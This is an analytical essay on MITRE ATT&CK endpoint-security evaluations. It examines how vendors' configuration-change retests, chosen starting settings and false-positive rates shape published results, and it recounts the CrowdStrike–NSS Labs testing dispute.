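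This is a reasonable answer for a buyer with time and expertise. But Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, on the 2025 round, reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE doesn't judge which outcomes are better. Forrester puts more of the blame on vendors, and says that those who talk mostly about beating competitors do their users a disservice. So MITRE's refusal to rank, which makes retests fair to other vendors, also leaves buyers more dependent on the vendors' own summaries. Some vendors disclose retests in these summaries. For the 2024 round, ESET captioned its screenshots of three detections as coming from the "config change run".

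In Trifiletti's article, Wen Masters, MITRE's vice president of cyber technologies, compares the evaluations to the certifications that builders and manufacturers earn, and calls them "a mark of readiness, not recognition". The comparison is compatible with retests, because a builder who fails an inspection can usually fix the fault and be inspected again. But it is imperfect, because a certificate shows the customer that the work passed, and MITRE says it does not pass or fail anyone.

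MITRE has also changed the test in ways that make sense only if vendors are competing. According to ESET, in 2024 MITRE stopped counting telemetry as a detection, used some substeps to check for false positives and counted the alerts on each product's dashboard, all to discourage vendors from trying to "detect everything". These changes could also make retests more informative, since a rule that fires on every use of a common command would raise the alert count. ESET does not say whether MITRE applied them to the configuration-change run.

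## The case for counting only first-run results

A buyer who wants to know how a product will handle the next intruder could ignore every detection flagged as following a configuration change, as several vendors recommend. Their best argument is that a vendor that has seen an attack can write a rule for that exact attack, so the retest measures how well the product detects an attack its makers already know.

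Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2023 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations* (2023) makes the case most fully. It calls the retest day a "do-over day" and points out that in a real intrusion "the attacker does not give you a second chance". It adds that MITRE sets no limit on what a vendor may change, and that vendors don't commit to putting the changes into the product they sell. Cynet's *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin* (2023) says vendors use the retest to look for "known missed threats", and jokes that every security practitioner would like to buy the time machine that makes this possible. (Both companies describe a separate day for retests in the 2023 round, though Cynet puts it third and Palo Alto Networks fourth.)

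In the retest, MITRE repeats the step that the vendor has already seen. Real defenders sometimes get another attempt too, because attackers come back, but by then the first intrusion may have done its damage, and the attacker can change a command as easily as the defender can change a rule.

### Unseen and disclosed attacks

The argument is about two different probabilities:

- P(detect | unseen) is the chance that a product detects an attack step that nobody has shown to the people who configured it.
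- P(detect | disclosed) is the chance that it detects a step after those people have seen that exact step and changed the product in response.

Customers mostly need to know how likely a product is to detect an attack step that has not been disclosed to the vendor. A first-run result is imperfect evidence of this, since vendors know in advance which group MITRE will imitate. A retest is evidence of P(detect | disclosed), the probability of detection once the vendor knows the step. That probability is close to 1 for most products and most steps, because a competent engineer can usually write a rule that matches a step if the sensor can record any trace of it. The buyer therefore learns little from a successful retest.

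Suppose there are 20 equally likely ways to carry out a step, and a product detects 12 of them under its starting configuration. MITRE happens to use one of the other eight. The vendor then writes a rule and asks for a retest.

| Configuration | Ways detected | P(detect given unseen) | Result on MITRE's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | Missed |
| With a narrow new rule | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | Detected |
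| With a broad new rule | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | Detected |

Both rules pass the retest, even though the narrow rule has barely improved the product and the broad rule has improved it a lot. A reader who sees only the flagged detection can't tell which rule the vendor wrote.

Detection rules can be very narrow. *Summiting the Pyramid*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's method for judging how easily attackers can evade a rule, gives the example of a rule that looks for a file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. An attacker can evade this rule by recompiling the tool with a one-byte difference. Such rules are on the method's lowest level, while rules based on behavior that is "core to technique", which the attacker can hardly avoid, are on level 5. After the first run, the vendor's engineers know exactly which files and commands MITRE used. They also have very little time, which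 favors rules near the bottom of the scale.

Vendors write narrow rules for ordinary use too. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, studied the rules of three commercial products. One Splunk rule looks for a particular remote-desktop program, RDPWInst.exe, run with certain options. One Elastic rule looks for email traffic on port 26, which one family of malware uses to communicate with its operators. Both rules are reasonable, but an attacker using a different program or port would avoid them. In each product, between 10% and 13% of techniques had only one rule. Virkud and colleagues conclude that products covering the same technique don't necessarily cover the same threats.

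A product that detects a technique carried out one way may miss it when the method changes. Shen and colleagues compared how many products recorded each technique in MITRE's 2020 and 2022 rounds. Every product recorded "Archive Collected Data", in which an intruder packs up files before stealing them, in 2020, but only one of 30 did in 2022. Shen and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in how MITRE carried out the same technique. This is indirect evidence about retests, since it concerns what sensors recorded rather than rules that vendors wrote in a hurry.

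A high probability of detecting unseen attacks, P(detect | unseen), is not enough either. A rule that fired on every launch of a Unix shell could achieve one, but Forrester points out that such launches can be harmless, so the rule would also give analysts too many false positives.

### What happens when the two probabilities are confused

The difference matters most when someone uses MITRE's results to predict the outcome of other attacks. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) used the 2018 results to model an attack on a power grid that begins with a phishing email and ends with control of the grid's remote devices. The paper set the chance of detection at each step to the share of the twelve tested vendors that had detected a matching step in MITRE's evaluation. It did this separately for three kinds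 of defender, who differ in how ambiguous an alert they can use.

In one version of the attack, the middle defender has a 0.75 chance of detecting the malware when it runs, 0.5 of detecting the password theft, and 0.17 of detecting the malware's message to its operators. It cannot detect the next two steps. The attacker's chance of reaching the target without a setback is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.83, or about 10%, which matches the figure Outkin and colleagues report.

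The formula treats first-run and flagged detections the same. Its figure of 0.75 means that nine of twelve vendors detected the malware. If, hypothetically, three of the nine had done so only after a configuration change, the first-run figure would be 0.5, and the attacker's chance of getting through would double to about 21%. A few flagged detections at one step can therefore substantially change an estimate for the whole attack.

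### Equal scores from different procedures

The second argument for first-run results is that they are easier to compare. In 2025, Sophos advertised 100% detection across all 90 substeps, with a footnote saying that the result came from the "Configuration Change" run. Cynet (2025) advertised 100% detection visibility in the same round "with no configuration changes". Sophos' figure describes a product whose vendor had the chance to fix its misses, and Cynet's describes a product on its first attempt. (They also measure different things, because visibility includes plain telemetry and Sophos was counting alerts that an analyst could act on.)

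Some vendors use the retest more than others. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* complains that some ask for a second, third or even fourth chance. In the 2023 round, the number of flagged detections ranged from none for seven vendors to 69 for one, according to a chart by Palo Alto Networks. A final score therefore depends partly on the product and partly on how many engineers the vendor sent, how long they worked and how much the company cared about the result.

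Readers can't correct for configuration changes by counting the detections flagged for them. WithSecure said it made a single change in 2023, yet the same chart gives it 41 flagged detections. One setting can affect dozens of substeps, while another vendor might write a separate rule for each. In the first run, every vendor gets one attempt at the same script, although their starting configurations are very different.

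MITRE's site lets readers make the fairer comparison, without detections flagged for configuration changes, but they have to change the default view. Palo Alto Networks' *ONLY Cortex Delivers 100% Protection and Detection in MITRE Engenuity* (2023) reports that the site could show three vendors side by side and included the flagged detections unless readers filtered them out. Cynet describes the same default for 2024 and tells readers to untick the box for configuration changes.

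A score that penalizes flagged detections, rather than ignoring them, can mislead. Shen and colleagues propose a "quality" score, which is the share of visible substeps that have no flag for delay or configuration change. They take a high score to mean that a product works well out of the box. But imagine a test of 100 substeps with no delayed detections. One product detects 50 of them and its vendor changes nothing, so its quality score is 1. Another detects 60 in the first run and 30 more after configuration changes, so its score is 60/90, or 0.67. The second product did better in the first run but scores lower because its vendor used the retest. First-run results should instead be compared by dividing each product's unflagged substeps by all the substeps in the test, which gives 0.5 and 0.6.

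### Who makes the argument

Most of the companies that want to discount flagged detections had few or none themselves. Palo Alto Networks advertised "zero configuration changes" in 2023, and leaving out its competitors' flagged detections made its lead look larger. It also said that without those detections its product was the only one with 100% visibility, although its own chart shows Cybereason and Cynet at 100% as well.

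VMware, which then sold the Carbon Black product, made the same argument after the 2022 round. It wrote that a flag means a vendor "ultimately received more credit for detection than they originally earned", and said it was the only industry leader to have needed no changes in four rounds. A year later, Palo Alto Networks' chart showed 19 flagged detections for VMware. VMware also claimed that customers can't make any of these changes themselves and would have to file a support ticket during an incident. That may be true of new sensor code, but it isn't true of every change, since ArcSight's customers could download the changed rules.

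WatchGuard's *What does MITRE Evaluation mean for you?*, written after the company's first evaluation in 2023, says a flag means that the product "didn't behave as it does in a real environment". WatchGuard had no flagged detections that year, but it missed about a fifth of the substeps, according to Palo Alto Networks, so a lack of flags doesn't show that a product did well.

Exabeam has less to gain. It takes in data from all the EDR vendors' products and wants more of those vendors to take part in the evaluations. But in its guide, Exabeam still tells analysts to be wary of frequent changes.

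Shen and colleagues make a broader academic argument about security evaluations in general, without singling out MITRE's retests. They write that in some evaluations the defending team knows about the attack beforehand and can make ad hoc adjustments, and that such tests can't reveal how a product performs against real threats. Their objection also applies to anything a vendor prepares for a known adversary before the first run.

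The vendors' interests are a good reason to check their factual claims, such as who had the only perfect score, but the argument about disclosed attacks would be just as sound if a vendor with 69 flagged detections had made it.

### When a first-run miss is misleading

Defenders of retests can reply that when a miss comes from a forgotten setting or a hidden record, the first run understates the probability that a properly installed product would detect an unseen attack. This reply is weaker the more the configuration change depended on having seen the attack.

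The argument for also counting results obtained after a configuration change is strongest when the change fixes a display fault, because the product had stored the record before the vendor knew what to look for. The stored record is evidence of how the product would handle unseen attacks, but it doesn't show that the product would have raised an alert, unless the hidden record was itself an alert.

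The reply also works fairly well for a sensor function that the vendor normally turns on. It would be more convincing with evidence from before the test, such as an installation guide that tells customers to enable the function. Without such evidence, the vendor may have picked the function from many optional ones because it now knew that this one would catch the attack.

The reply fails for a rule that the vendor wrote after seeing the step. Jiang, whose own company took part in 2020, describes a vendor that misses the step, learns what method the attacker used, and asks MITRE to attack again, after which "suddenly, there was a new detection". He also reports that about two-thirds of all flagged detections in that round were in the most detailed category, Technique. Some of these may have come from existing rules that a vendor switched on, but a display setting that reveals raw records would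 normally produce only a Telemetry detection.

Even where the reply succeeds, it may not help the customer much. Jiang points out that after a display change, MITRE's team is looking at a non-standard version of the product. A customer with the standard version would still see nothing, and might not know there was a setting to change.

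## The case that the starting configuration matters more

Suppose two vendors sell the same detection engine, and both raise its sensitivity by two levels. One makes the change the evening before the test, and MITRE publishes the extra detections without a flag. The other makes it after the first run, and MITRE marks each extra detection as depending on a configuration change. Both products behave identically after the change, but only the first vendor can advertise that it needed no changes. The second vendor knew more about the attack, but a general increase in sensitivity hardly depends on that knowledge.

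The main reason to worry more about the starting configuration than about retests is that a vendor's original settings affect every substep. A reader who filters out the flagged detections still gets results that depend on those settings. Jiang thinks MITRE should make these settings more visible to readers. Forrester lists settings that are "unrealistic for a real-world environment" among the likely explanations when a vendor claims 100%.

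Frank Duff acknowledged to Vamosi in 2021 that vendors have to "decide what they want evaluated and how they want it evaluated". He called this "picking your poison", and said some vendors turn "sensitivity up to 11" while others switch on a sensor they use only some of the time.

He also gave a reason for leaving the choice to vendors. MITRE met very little resistance to publishing every result, partly because it had designed the evaluations so that vendors supply and configure the defense themselves. A vendor that does badly can't easily blame MITRE for setting up its product wrong.

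### Two published configurations

CrowdStrike's entry in the 2018 APT3 round shows how far a starting configuration can be from the default. The company used full data collection, set cloud detection to "Aggressive" and detection of adware and other unwanted programs to "Moderate", the third of five levels, and said it had changed nothing else. It told MITRE that all antivirus detection in its Falcon product is off by default. The product was a standard bundle plus the OverWatch threat-hunting option, so a customer without OverWatch would not have received the OverWatch emails that counted as detections.

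The default settings are a poor guide to whether a typical customer had this configuration. Antivirus detection and prevention were both off by default, so a customer who never changed the settings would have had no antivirus detection and no blocking. Few organizations buy endpoint security for that. Most customers probably turned both on, at a level that kept false alarms tolerable. We can only guess whether many of them chose "Aggressive" or collected all the optional data, because CrowdStrike's entry gives no figures.

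A vendor can also choose which product to enter. According to Jiang, Elastic did not use its own EDR product in the 2020 Carbanak and FIN7 round, but entered a combination of Sysmon, Winlogbeat (a free program that forwards Windows event logs) and Elastic's own software. Jiang suggests that Elastic may have done this for commercial promotion or for the public benefit. He points out that the switch is "completely invisible" to someone who looks only at the results.

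A buyer who wanted to know how well Elastic's EDR sensor worked therefore learned nothing from this entry. An organization that already used Elastic with the free tools learned a lot more, because it could build a similar setup. It would still have had to match Elastic's settings, since Sysmon records only what its user configures it to record.

By 2025, vendors were entering whole collections of products. Forrester reports that Trend Micro used modules for endpoint, network and cloud security and for exposure management, which looks for weaknesses before an attacker does. Cyberani entered a log-analysis system, threat intelligence and a sandbox for suspicious files, among other tools, as part of its managed service. A customer who had bought only the endpoint module from one of these vendors would have had less data, and the configuration-change flag would not show this.

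An important gap in the argument is that MITRE runs each product under a single starting configuration, so its results can't show how many detections a vendor gained by moving away from the default. Readers can only estimate the effect of the original settings, although they can count flagged detections.

### Why a very sensitive product can be useless

A detection rule has to separate malicious events from harmless ones that look similar. Raising the sensitivity lowers the amount of evidence the product needs before it alerts, so it catches more of the attack but also flags more legitimate work by administrators. The number of these false alarms depends heavily on how much harmless activity there is, and a small test range has very little.

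In a hypothetical example, each computer produces 1,000 harmless events a day that the product has to judge. The product wrongly alerts on one in a million of them at moderate sensitivity and one in 100,000 at high sensitivity.

| Setting | Attack substeps detected | False alerts per day, 10 computers | False alerts per day, 10,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 70 of 100 | 0.01 | 10 |
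| High | 85 of 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

On the ten-computer range, the high setting looks better in every way, because a test lasting a few days will probably produce no false alerts. In the company with 10,000 computers, it produces 100 false alerts every day. At fifteen minutes each, reviewing them takes 25 hours a day, or the full time of about three analysts. If the company has one analyst, most alerts will go unread, possibly including the real ones.

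MITRE's range in 2020 was about this small. Jiang writes that it had no more than ten endpoints and that the evaluation did not take false positives into account. He also found that a simple phishing document could trigger more than 100 alerts in some products. Duff said that the range was "not supposed to be realistic". A vendor that turned up its product's sensitivity for that round had a good chance of gaining detections, with almost no penalty in the published results.

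#### The checks that MITRE added in 2024

In 2024, MITRE made this drawback visible by adding background noise, false-positive checks and alert counts broken down by severity. Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) lists 20 false-positive substeps and 80 malicious ones in the detection test. For the protection test, it lists 28 false-positive substeps (the company's blog post on the same round gives 30) and 21 malicious ones. According to the guide, MITRE could now assess whether vendors kept their accuracy "without defaulting to overly aggressive configurations".

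In *The Numbers Game*, a post for the participating vendor Bitdefender, Zugec (2024) calls the false-positive substeps "booby traps". They are a deliberately hard test. For example, MITRE generated some of the harmless noise with AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, which attackers also use.

William Booth of MITRE told CyberScoop that certain vendors had detected 100% of the malicious activity but with a false-positive rate of 90%. Some even had a higher false-positive rate than detection rate. The 90% covers only the harmless actions that MITRE chose to check, so it does not mean that nine out of ten alerts in a customer's network would be false. But an alert from such a product is weak evidence that the event was malicious, since the product was only 1.1 times as likely to raise one for a malicious action as for a harmless one (100% divided by 90%).

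Bitdefender's product, by comparison, had 91% analytic coverage and six false positives, according to Zugec. If those six were among the 20 benign actions in the detection test, the false-positive rate was 30%, and the product was about three times as likely to raise an alert for a malicious action as for a benign one. A buyer who looked only at detection rates would have ranked it below the products with 100% detection and a 90% false-positive rate.

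The alert counts varied even more:

| Measure in the 2024 round | Figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total for one vendor | Over 1,000,000 | Forrester |
| High- and critical-severity alerts | From under 10 to over 5,000 | Forrester |
| Average for all 19 vendors | Over 60,520 | ThreatDown |
| Average for Bitdefender's competitors | 35,000 | Zugec |
| Median for Bitdefender's competitors | 209 | Zugec |

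Bitdefender's average differs from the one in ThreatDown's *2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation results*. The two may have counted different things, or one may have counted alerts per scenario and the other in total. Neither average describes a normal product well, because one vendor with a million alerts is enough to add more than 52,000 to the average of 19 vendors. ThreatDown compared its own 504 alerts with the average, which is very easy to beat. But it also presented its result as what customers would get "with default settings", and few vendors make that claim.

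Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation To The True Cost* converts the alert counts into money. It assumes that the LockBit ransomware hits 10,000 endpoints, that an average alert is one kilobyte, and that a company pays $0.30 per gigabyte to bring alerts into its central log system. The cost then ranges by vendor from $0.006 to $471.192. These amounts imply two alerts per endpoint at the low end and 157,064 at the high end.

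Even the higher bill is small for a company with 10,000 computers under attack. The analysts' time would cost far more. At one minute per alert, reviewing 157,064 alerts would take one person about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work. In practice, the analysts would mute the alerts or lower the sensitivity instead, and they would no longer have the configuration that produced the published result.

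In 2024, MITRE also had its own analysts operate the product consoles, which vendors had run in earlier years, according to SentinelOne's account in Channel Post MEA's *SentinelOne Again Sets the Standard In MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024). Vendor staff know where to look among thousands of alerts, whereas an outside analyst has to find the relevant one roughly as a customer would.

#### What an alert count leaves out

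A low alert count doesn't prove that a vendor chose moderate settings. In 2024 ESET entered a module that groups related detections into incidents, and ESET (2024) credits it with removing much of the noise. The underlying rules can stay just as sensitive while the analyst sees fewer items. Grouping helps the analyst, but it means the count depends on grouping as well as sensitivity. In the 2025 round, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET showed a handful of detections per scenario while Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds, but Forrester points out that the first three did not necessarily see less of the attack.

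The false-positive checks are harder to get around by grouping, but there are only a few. Zugec notes that they cover just a subset of the false positives a product might produce. Twenty harmless actions can expose a product that raises alerts on nearly everything, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how many false alerts thousands of employees would trigger with software that MITRE never installed.

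False positives matter more when a product blocks activity, because they can stop someone's work. In 2025 MITRE ran a protection test that consisted entirely of harmless activity, and Forrester reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Cynet and Sophos had advertised perfect detection results for the same round. MITRE itself dropped another of the seven protection tests, in which an intruder altered the trust settings between login systems, because the intruder's changes were too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration.

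These measures make an extreme starting configuration less attractive, and they probably help buyers more than the flag does on this problem. But they don't show what a customer with ordinary settings would have detected.

### Who chooses the settings in other tests

Other testers give vendors less freedom. Many work with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit whose members include testers and vendors. AMTSO's *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018) strongly recommend that testers use "the most common (e.g. default) settings" and then attack the product with a statistically meaningful number of real threats. The aim is to measure how well the product protects its user. Testing a vendor-tuned configuration would not measure this unless most customers tuned their products the same way.

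AMTSO also has a formal protocol for how testers and vendors deal with each other, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), which is open to any tester. AMTSO's template for test plans now cites a later version, 1.3. SE Labs, a British testing company, has used this system for years. Its *Q4 2018 Endpoint Protection Test Plan* (Edwards, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2018), prepared jointly with AMTSO, covers tests of enterprise, small-business and consumer products under the first version of the standard. According to SE Labs' *Public endpoint test notification*, vendors can see what the company will test, how and when, and send comments to AMTSO. This lets a vendor object to a bad setup in advance without giving it control of the settings.

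The Polish foundation AVLab has a more specific rule in its January 2026 test plan. It tests products in at least their default configuration, and if a developer asks for stricter settings, it applies them and reports the change in the test summary (AVLab, 2026). This is in effect a configuration-change flag for the starting configuration, and it shows readers whether the vendor asked for stricter settings, which MITRE's flag does not. Publishing both default and hardened results would be even better, but would roughly double the work.

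AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, runs a test closer to MITRE's. For its *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2025* (2025), it ran a twelve-step attack against CrowdStrike's Falcon Pro in "Detection Only" mode and assessed the ratio of signal to noise. So two quite different organizations have found it necessary to measure noise when they test detection with blocking switched off.

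Sophos wants testers to configure products "optimally" or in an equivalent way for every vendor, such as by running all products on default settings or having each vendor configure its own according to best practice. MITRE treats vendors equally by letting each choose its own settings, but those settings are not equivalent if one vendor aims for best practice and another for the most detections. What counts as optimal also depends on the customer, since the best settings for a bank with a large security team would overwhelm a small business.

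Sophos also wants vendors to have a reasonable opportunity to guide and verify the setup. Testers sometimes get it wrong, so the request has some merit even though it sounds self-serving.

### When the tester gets it wrong: CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired the testing company NSS Labs to test Falcon privately, and was unhappy with the work. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that one complaint was that legitimate applications such as Skype came up as malicious. CrowdStrike then declined to take part in a public test.

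NSS Labs went ahead without CrowdStrike's consent. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2* reports that NSS Labs considered any product "good enough to sell to the public" good enough to test. NSS Labs found a company willing to help it buy Falcon. When CrowdStrike discovered the account, it cut off access to the cloud service that Falcon depends on, and NSS Labs could not finish the test.

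CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on February 10, 2017, and asked for an order to stop it from publishing its test results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused three days later. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2017), the judge found that the public had "a very real interest" in information about products on the market, and that CrowdStrike could respond publicly if the data turned out to be wrong. The judge described the results as "likely true and legitimately obtained", but ruled on contracts, trade secrets and the public interest without examining Falcon's settings.

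NSS Labs published its report the next day. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017) gives Falcon's score as 74.17%. CRN's *CrowdStrike and Malwarebytes slam NSS Labs AV report* (2017) gives 73.2% for "security effectiveness" and a rating of "caution". Of the 13 vendors, only Malwarebytes scored lower, and the other eleven scored at least 89.5%. CrowdStrike replied that NSS Labs had run the test with all of Falcon's prevention capabilities disabled. In March, NSS Labs said that it had not given Falcon a zero for the parts it could not complete, and that Falcon had already missed attacks before CrowdStrike cut the connection.

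In May 2019 NSS Labs retracted the result and apologized to CrowdStrike. It said that its testing had been incomplete and that "the product was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so NSS Labs may have agreed to wording it would not otherwise have chosen. But the configuration probably was wrong, because NSS Labs made a specific admission about its own work, and that admission matched what CrowdStrike had said in the days after publication. It is not known how well Falcon would have scored with the right settings.

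The case is strong evidence that a result isn't trustworthy just because the tester chose the settings. For more than two years, buyers could find a low public score for a product that the tester had not set up properly. The judge suggested a public rebuttal, but this did not settle the matter because most buyers could not check who was right about the settings.

A rule to use the default settings might not have helped either. CrowdStrike told MITRE in 2018 that Falcon's prevention was off by default. If that was also true when NSS Labs ran its test, a tester who followed AMTSO's example of "default" literally would have made the same mistake. AMTSO actually recommends using the most common settings, and for a product like this the tester has to find out what those are.

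Letting the vendor check the setup is a remedy only if the vendor takes part, and CrowdStrike had refused to. A tester that needs the vendor's approval also can't publish anything the vendor dislikes. NSS Labs feared this problem across the whole industry. In September 2018 it sued CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec and AMTSO on antitrust grounds over the testing protocol. According to JD Supra's summary, it accused the three vendors of conspiring to prevent independent tests that would uncover deficiencies in their products. CrowdStrike called the suit groundless, and its part in the case ended with the 2019 settlement. Both NSS Labs and the vendors had a commercial interest in the outcome.

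Testers can reduce the risk by publishing the planned settings and inviting corrections, as in the AMTSO process, then deciding for themselves which corrections to accept. Before they start scoring, they can also run a sample that the product should certainly block. If the product doesn't block it, prevention is probably off. This check takes a few minutes and would be just as useful for a preset defense in a trial of AI attackers.

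## How much configuration changes altered the published results

In the 2020 round, about 9% of the detections MITRE published depended on a configuration change. The effect varied widely by vendor. Some made no configuration changes, while one vendor in 2023 used them to raise its analytic coverage (the share of substeps with an analytic detection) from 78% to 98%.

### The count for 2020

Jiang reviewed the results of all 29 vendors in the 2020 round and found configuration changes for 24 of them, averaging 28 each and ranging from 4 to 88. These "changes" are almost certainly flagged detections rather than separate alterations to the products. They total about 672 (24 × 28), which is close to 9% of the 7,350 detections in the dataset that Shen and colleagues compiled (about 660). If Jiang had counted alterations, the two numbers would match only by coincidence, since one alteration can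 produce dozens of detections.

Both counts come from MITRE's published results, so the match supports Jiang's arithmetic but doesn't show whether MITRE's labels are correct. His employer, CyCraft, had very few flags that year, which gave it a reason to draw attention to other vendors' flags, but anyone with the data can repeat the count.

Jiang also broke the flagged detections down by category. The last column applies his percentages to the total of 672:

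| Category | Share of flagged detections | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | 67.9% | 456 |
| Tactic | 4.9% | 33 |
| General | 9.6% | 65 |
| Telemetry | 17.6% | 118 |

About 82% of the flagged detections were analytic. Jiang takes this as a sign that vendors did their best to raise their results to the most detailed categories. He also thinks vendors are getting better at configuration changes as they learn how the evaluation works.

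At that time MITRE could still list several detections for one substep, so dividing these numbers by the attack's 174 substeps does not give the share of substeps on which a vendor improved. Two new rules might fire on the same command and produce two flagged detections for one substep. The vendor with 88 flagged detections may therefore have improved its result on fewer than half of the substeps. A new rule might also produce a Technique detection on a substep where the product already had telemetry from the first run, which would make the result more detailed without filling a gap.

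Configuration changes affected at most about 13% of the published results, and probably less. With 29 vendors and 174 substeps, there were 5,046 results (slightly fewer in practice, because some vendors had no sensor for Linux). The 13% figure assumes that every flagged detection fell on a different substep.

It is harder to tell how many of the affected results had been complete misses. The 118 flagged Telemetry detections probably replaced misses, because a vendor has little reason to ask for telemetry on a substep where it already has some. The 456 Technique detections could have replaced a mixture of misses and telemetry.

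### Flags across the first four rounds

Shen and colleagues have the largest published analysis of MITRE's results. Their dataset has about 16,400 detections from 37 vendors in the four rounds from 2018 to 2022. They scored both products and techniques on four measures:

- visibility, the share of substeps that a product recorded at all
- analytic coverage, which they define as the share of those visible substeps on which it raised an analytic detection
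- confidence, which gives a Technique detection four times the weight of plain telemetry
- quality, which counts flagged substeps against a product

They also turned the 2022 attack into graphs linking each step to the earlier steps it depended on, and found that 25 of the 30 products had recorded enough to follow the attack from start to finish.

The products improved a lot by most of these measures. Average analytic coverage across techniques rose from 69.8% in 2020 to 85.5% in 2022. The visibility of AhnLab's product, the weakest in 2020, rose from 52% to 76%. The median confidence score across techniques rose from 50% in 2019 to 72% in 2020 and 88% in 2022.

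The first three measures don't account for flags, however, so some of the improvement may come from vendors making better use of retests, as Jiang's remark suggests. Shen and colleagues don't separate this effect from other causes of improvement, and nobody seems to have published the share of flagged detections for 2019 or 2022.

#### What the quality score can and cannot tell us

The quality score does take flags into account. In 2020, OpenText and Deep Instinct had the lowest scores, at around 60%, while SentinelOne, ReaQta and CyCraft were close to 100%. So about 40% of the substeps that OpenText's product saw had a flag, and some of these flags presumably came from ArcSight's second set of rules. But the score treats delays and configuration changes alike, and by Jiang's count 21 of the 29 vendors had delayed detections that year, so a low score doesn't show how much a vendor changed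 its configuration.

The scores for individual techniques have the same problem. The lowest in 2020 was 54.2%, for stealing passwords from the places where programs store them, which MITRE tested by using a malicious tool to read the passwords saved in the Chrome browser. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that detecting this "usually requires human analysis" is too strong, because a score of 54.2% means that only 46% of the visible results had a flag. By 2020 MITRE had also stopped crediting vendors' analysts, and a delay could mean that a product needed more time to process its data.

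The claim that some techniques are harder to detect without adjusting the product to its surroundings is better supported. For example, programs constantly exchange data with each other, and which exchanges are normal depends on the programs a company uses. Shen and colleagues count only four products in the 2022 round that needed no extra effort to detect techniques of this kind.

They also report that quality scores rose from round to round between 2019 and 2022. There are at least two possible explanations besides vendors relying less on configuration changes. Removing the analysts in 2020 also removed their late messages, which should have raised the scores by itself. The switch to one detection per substep in 2022 may also have affected how many substeps had a flag.

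### Before and after in 2023

For the 2023 round, Cynet compares three vendors' results before and after configuration changes, and complains that these vendors advertised the higher figures without mentioning the changes. One vendor's visibility rose from 85% to 100%.

Cynet does not name the vendor that rose from 85% to 100%, but if the figures below are right, it was either CrowdStrike or Microsoft. eSecurity Planet (2023) lists the published visibility of 29 vendors, and only CrowdStrike, Cybereason, Cynet, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks had 100%. When Palo Alto Networks left out the flagged detections in its own chart, only Cybereason, Cynet and Palo Alto Networks still had 100%. Cynet's *How To Interpret The MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK® Evaluations* is consistent with this, since it puts two large companies level with Cynet before any changes.

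MITRE tested both of them on all 143 substeps, so the percentages can be turned back into counts. Both 121 and 122 substeps round to 85%. Taking 122:

| Result | Substeps | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in the first run | 122 | 85.3% |
| Added after configuration changes | 21 | 14.7% |
| Detected in total | 143 | 100% |

If the vendor detected 121 substeps in the first run, the configuration changes would have added 22. Whether or not that count is right, the vendor ended with no misses, and about one in seven of its final detections depended on a change.

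Configuration changes moved the product into a tie for first place. Its first-run score of 85% would have put it 13th on eSecurity Planet's list. Some of the vendors above it may also have used changes to reach their scores, so it could have ranked higher than 13th, but not lower, if only first-run results were compared.

Cynet's other two comparisons concern analytic coverage, here measured over all substeps. One vendor went from 96% to 100%, a gain of six substeps out of 143. The other went from 78% to 98%, gaining 28 or 29 substeps to reach 140. (If this vendor skipped the Linux part of the attack, it faced only 132 substeps and gained 26 or 27.) A fifth of its final analytic detections depended on configuration changes, though its product had probably already recorded some of these substeps as telemetry in the first run.

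These are unlikely to be typical. Cynet competes with the vendors it describes and had every reason to pick striking cases.

#### Limits for vendors with known flag counts

For a few other vendors, the published visibility and the number of flagged detections give a range for visibility in the first run. The highest figure assumes that every flagged substep was already visible as telemetry. The lowest assumes that the product missed all of them and that each flagged detection fell on a different substep. The flag counts come from Palo Alto Networks' chart, except Cynet's, which is the company's own claim.

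| Vendor | Published visibility | Flagged detections | Possible visibility in the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynet | 143 of 143 | 0 | 100% |
| WatchGuard | 104 of 132 | 0 | 79% |
| VMware | 103 of 143 | 19 | 59% to 72% |
| WithSecure | 96 of 143 | 41 | 38% to 67% |

The range for WithSecure is too wide to be of much use. The vendor's configuration change may have revealed dozens of substeps that were not visible before, or it may have added an explanation to data that was already visible. The filter on MITRE's site can show which happened for a particular substep only if the results include what the product showed before the change.

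### Results after changes in 2024 and 2025

MITRE's site has the first-run results for 2024, but vendors mostly advertised a single figure. Palo Alto Networks' product had Technique detections for all 80 malicious substeps with no configuration changes, so its first-run and final results were the same.

Comparing shares of flagged detections between 2024 and earlier rounds would be misleading because MITRE had stopped counting telemetry by 2024. In 2020, 17.6% of flagged detections were telemetry, and the later rules would have excluded them.

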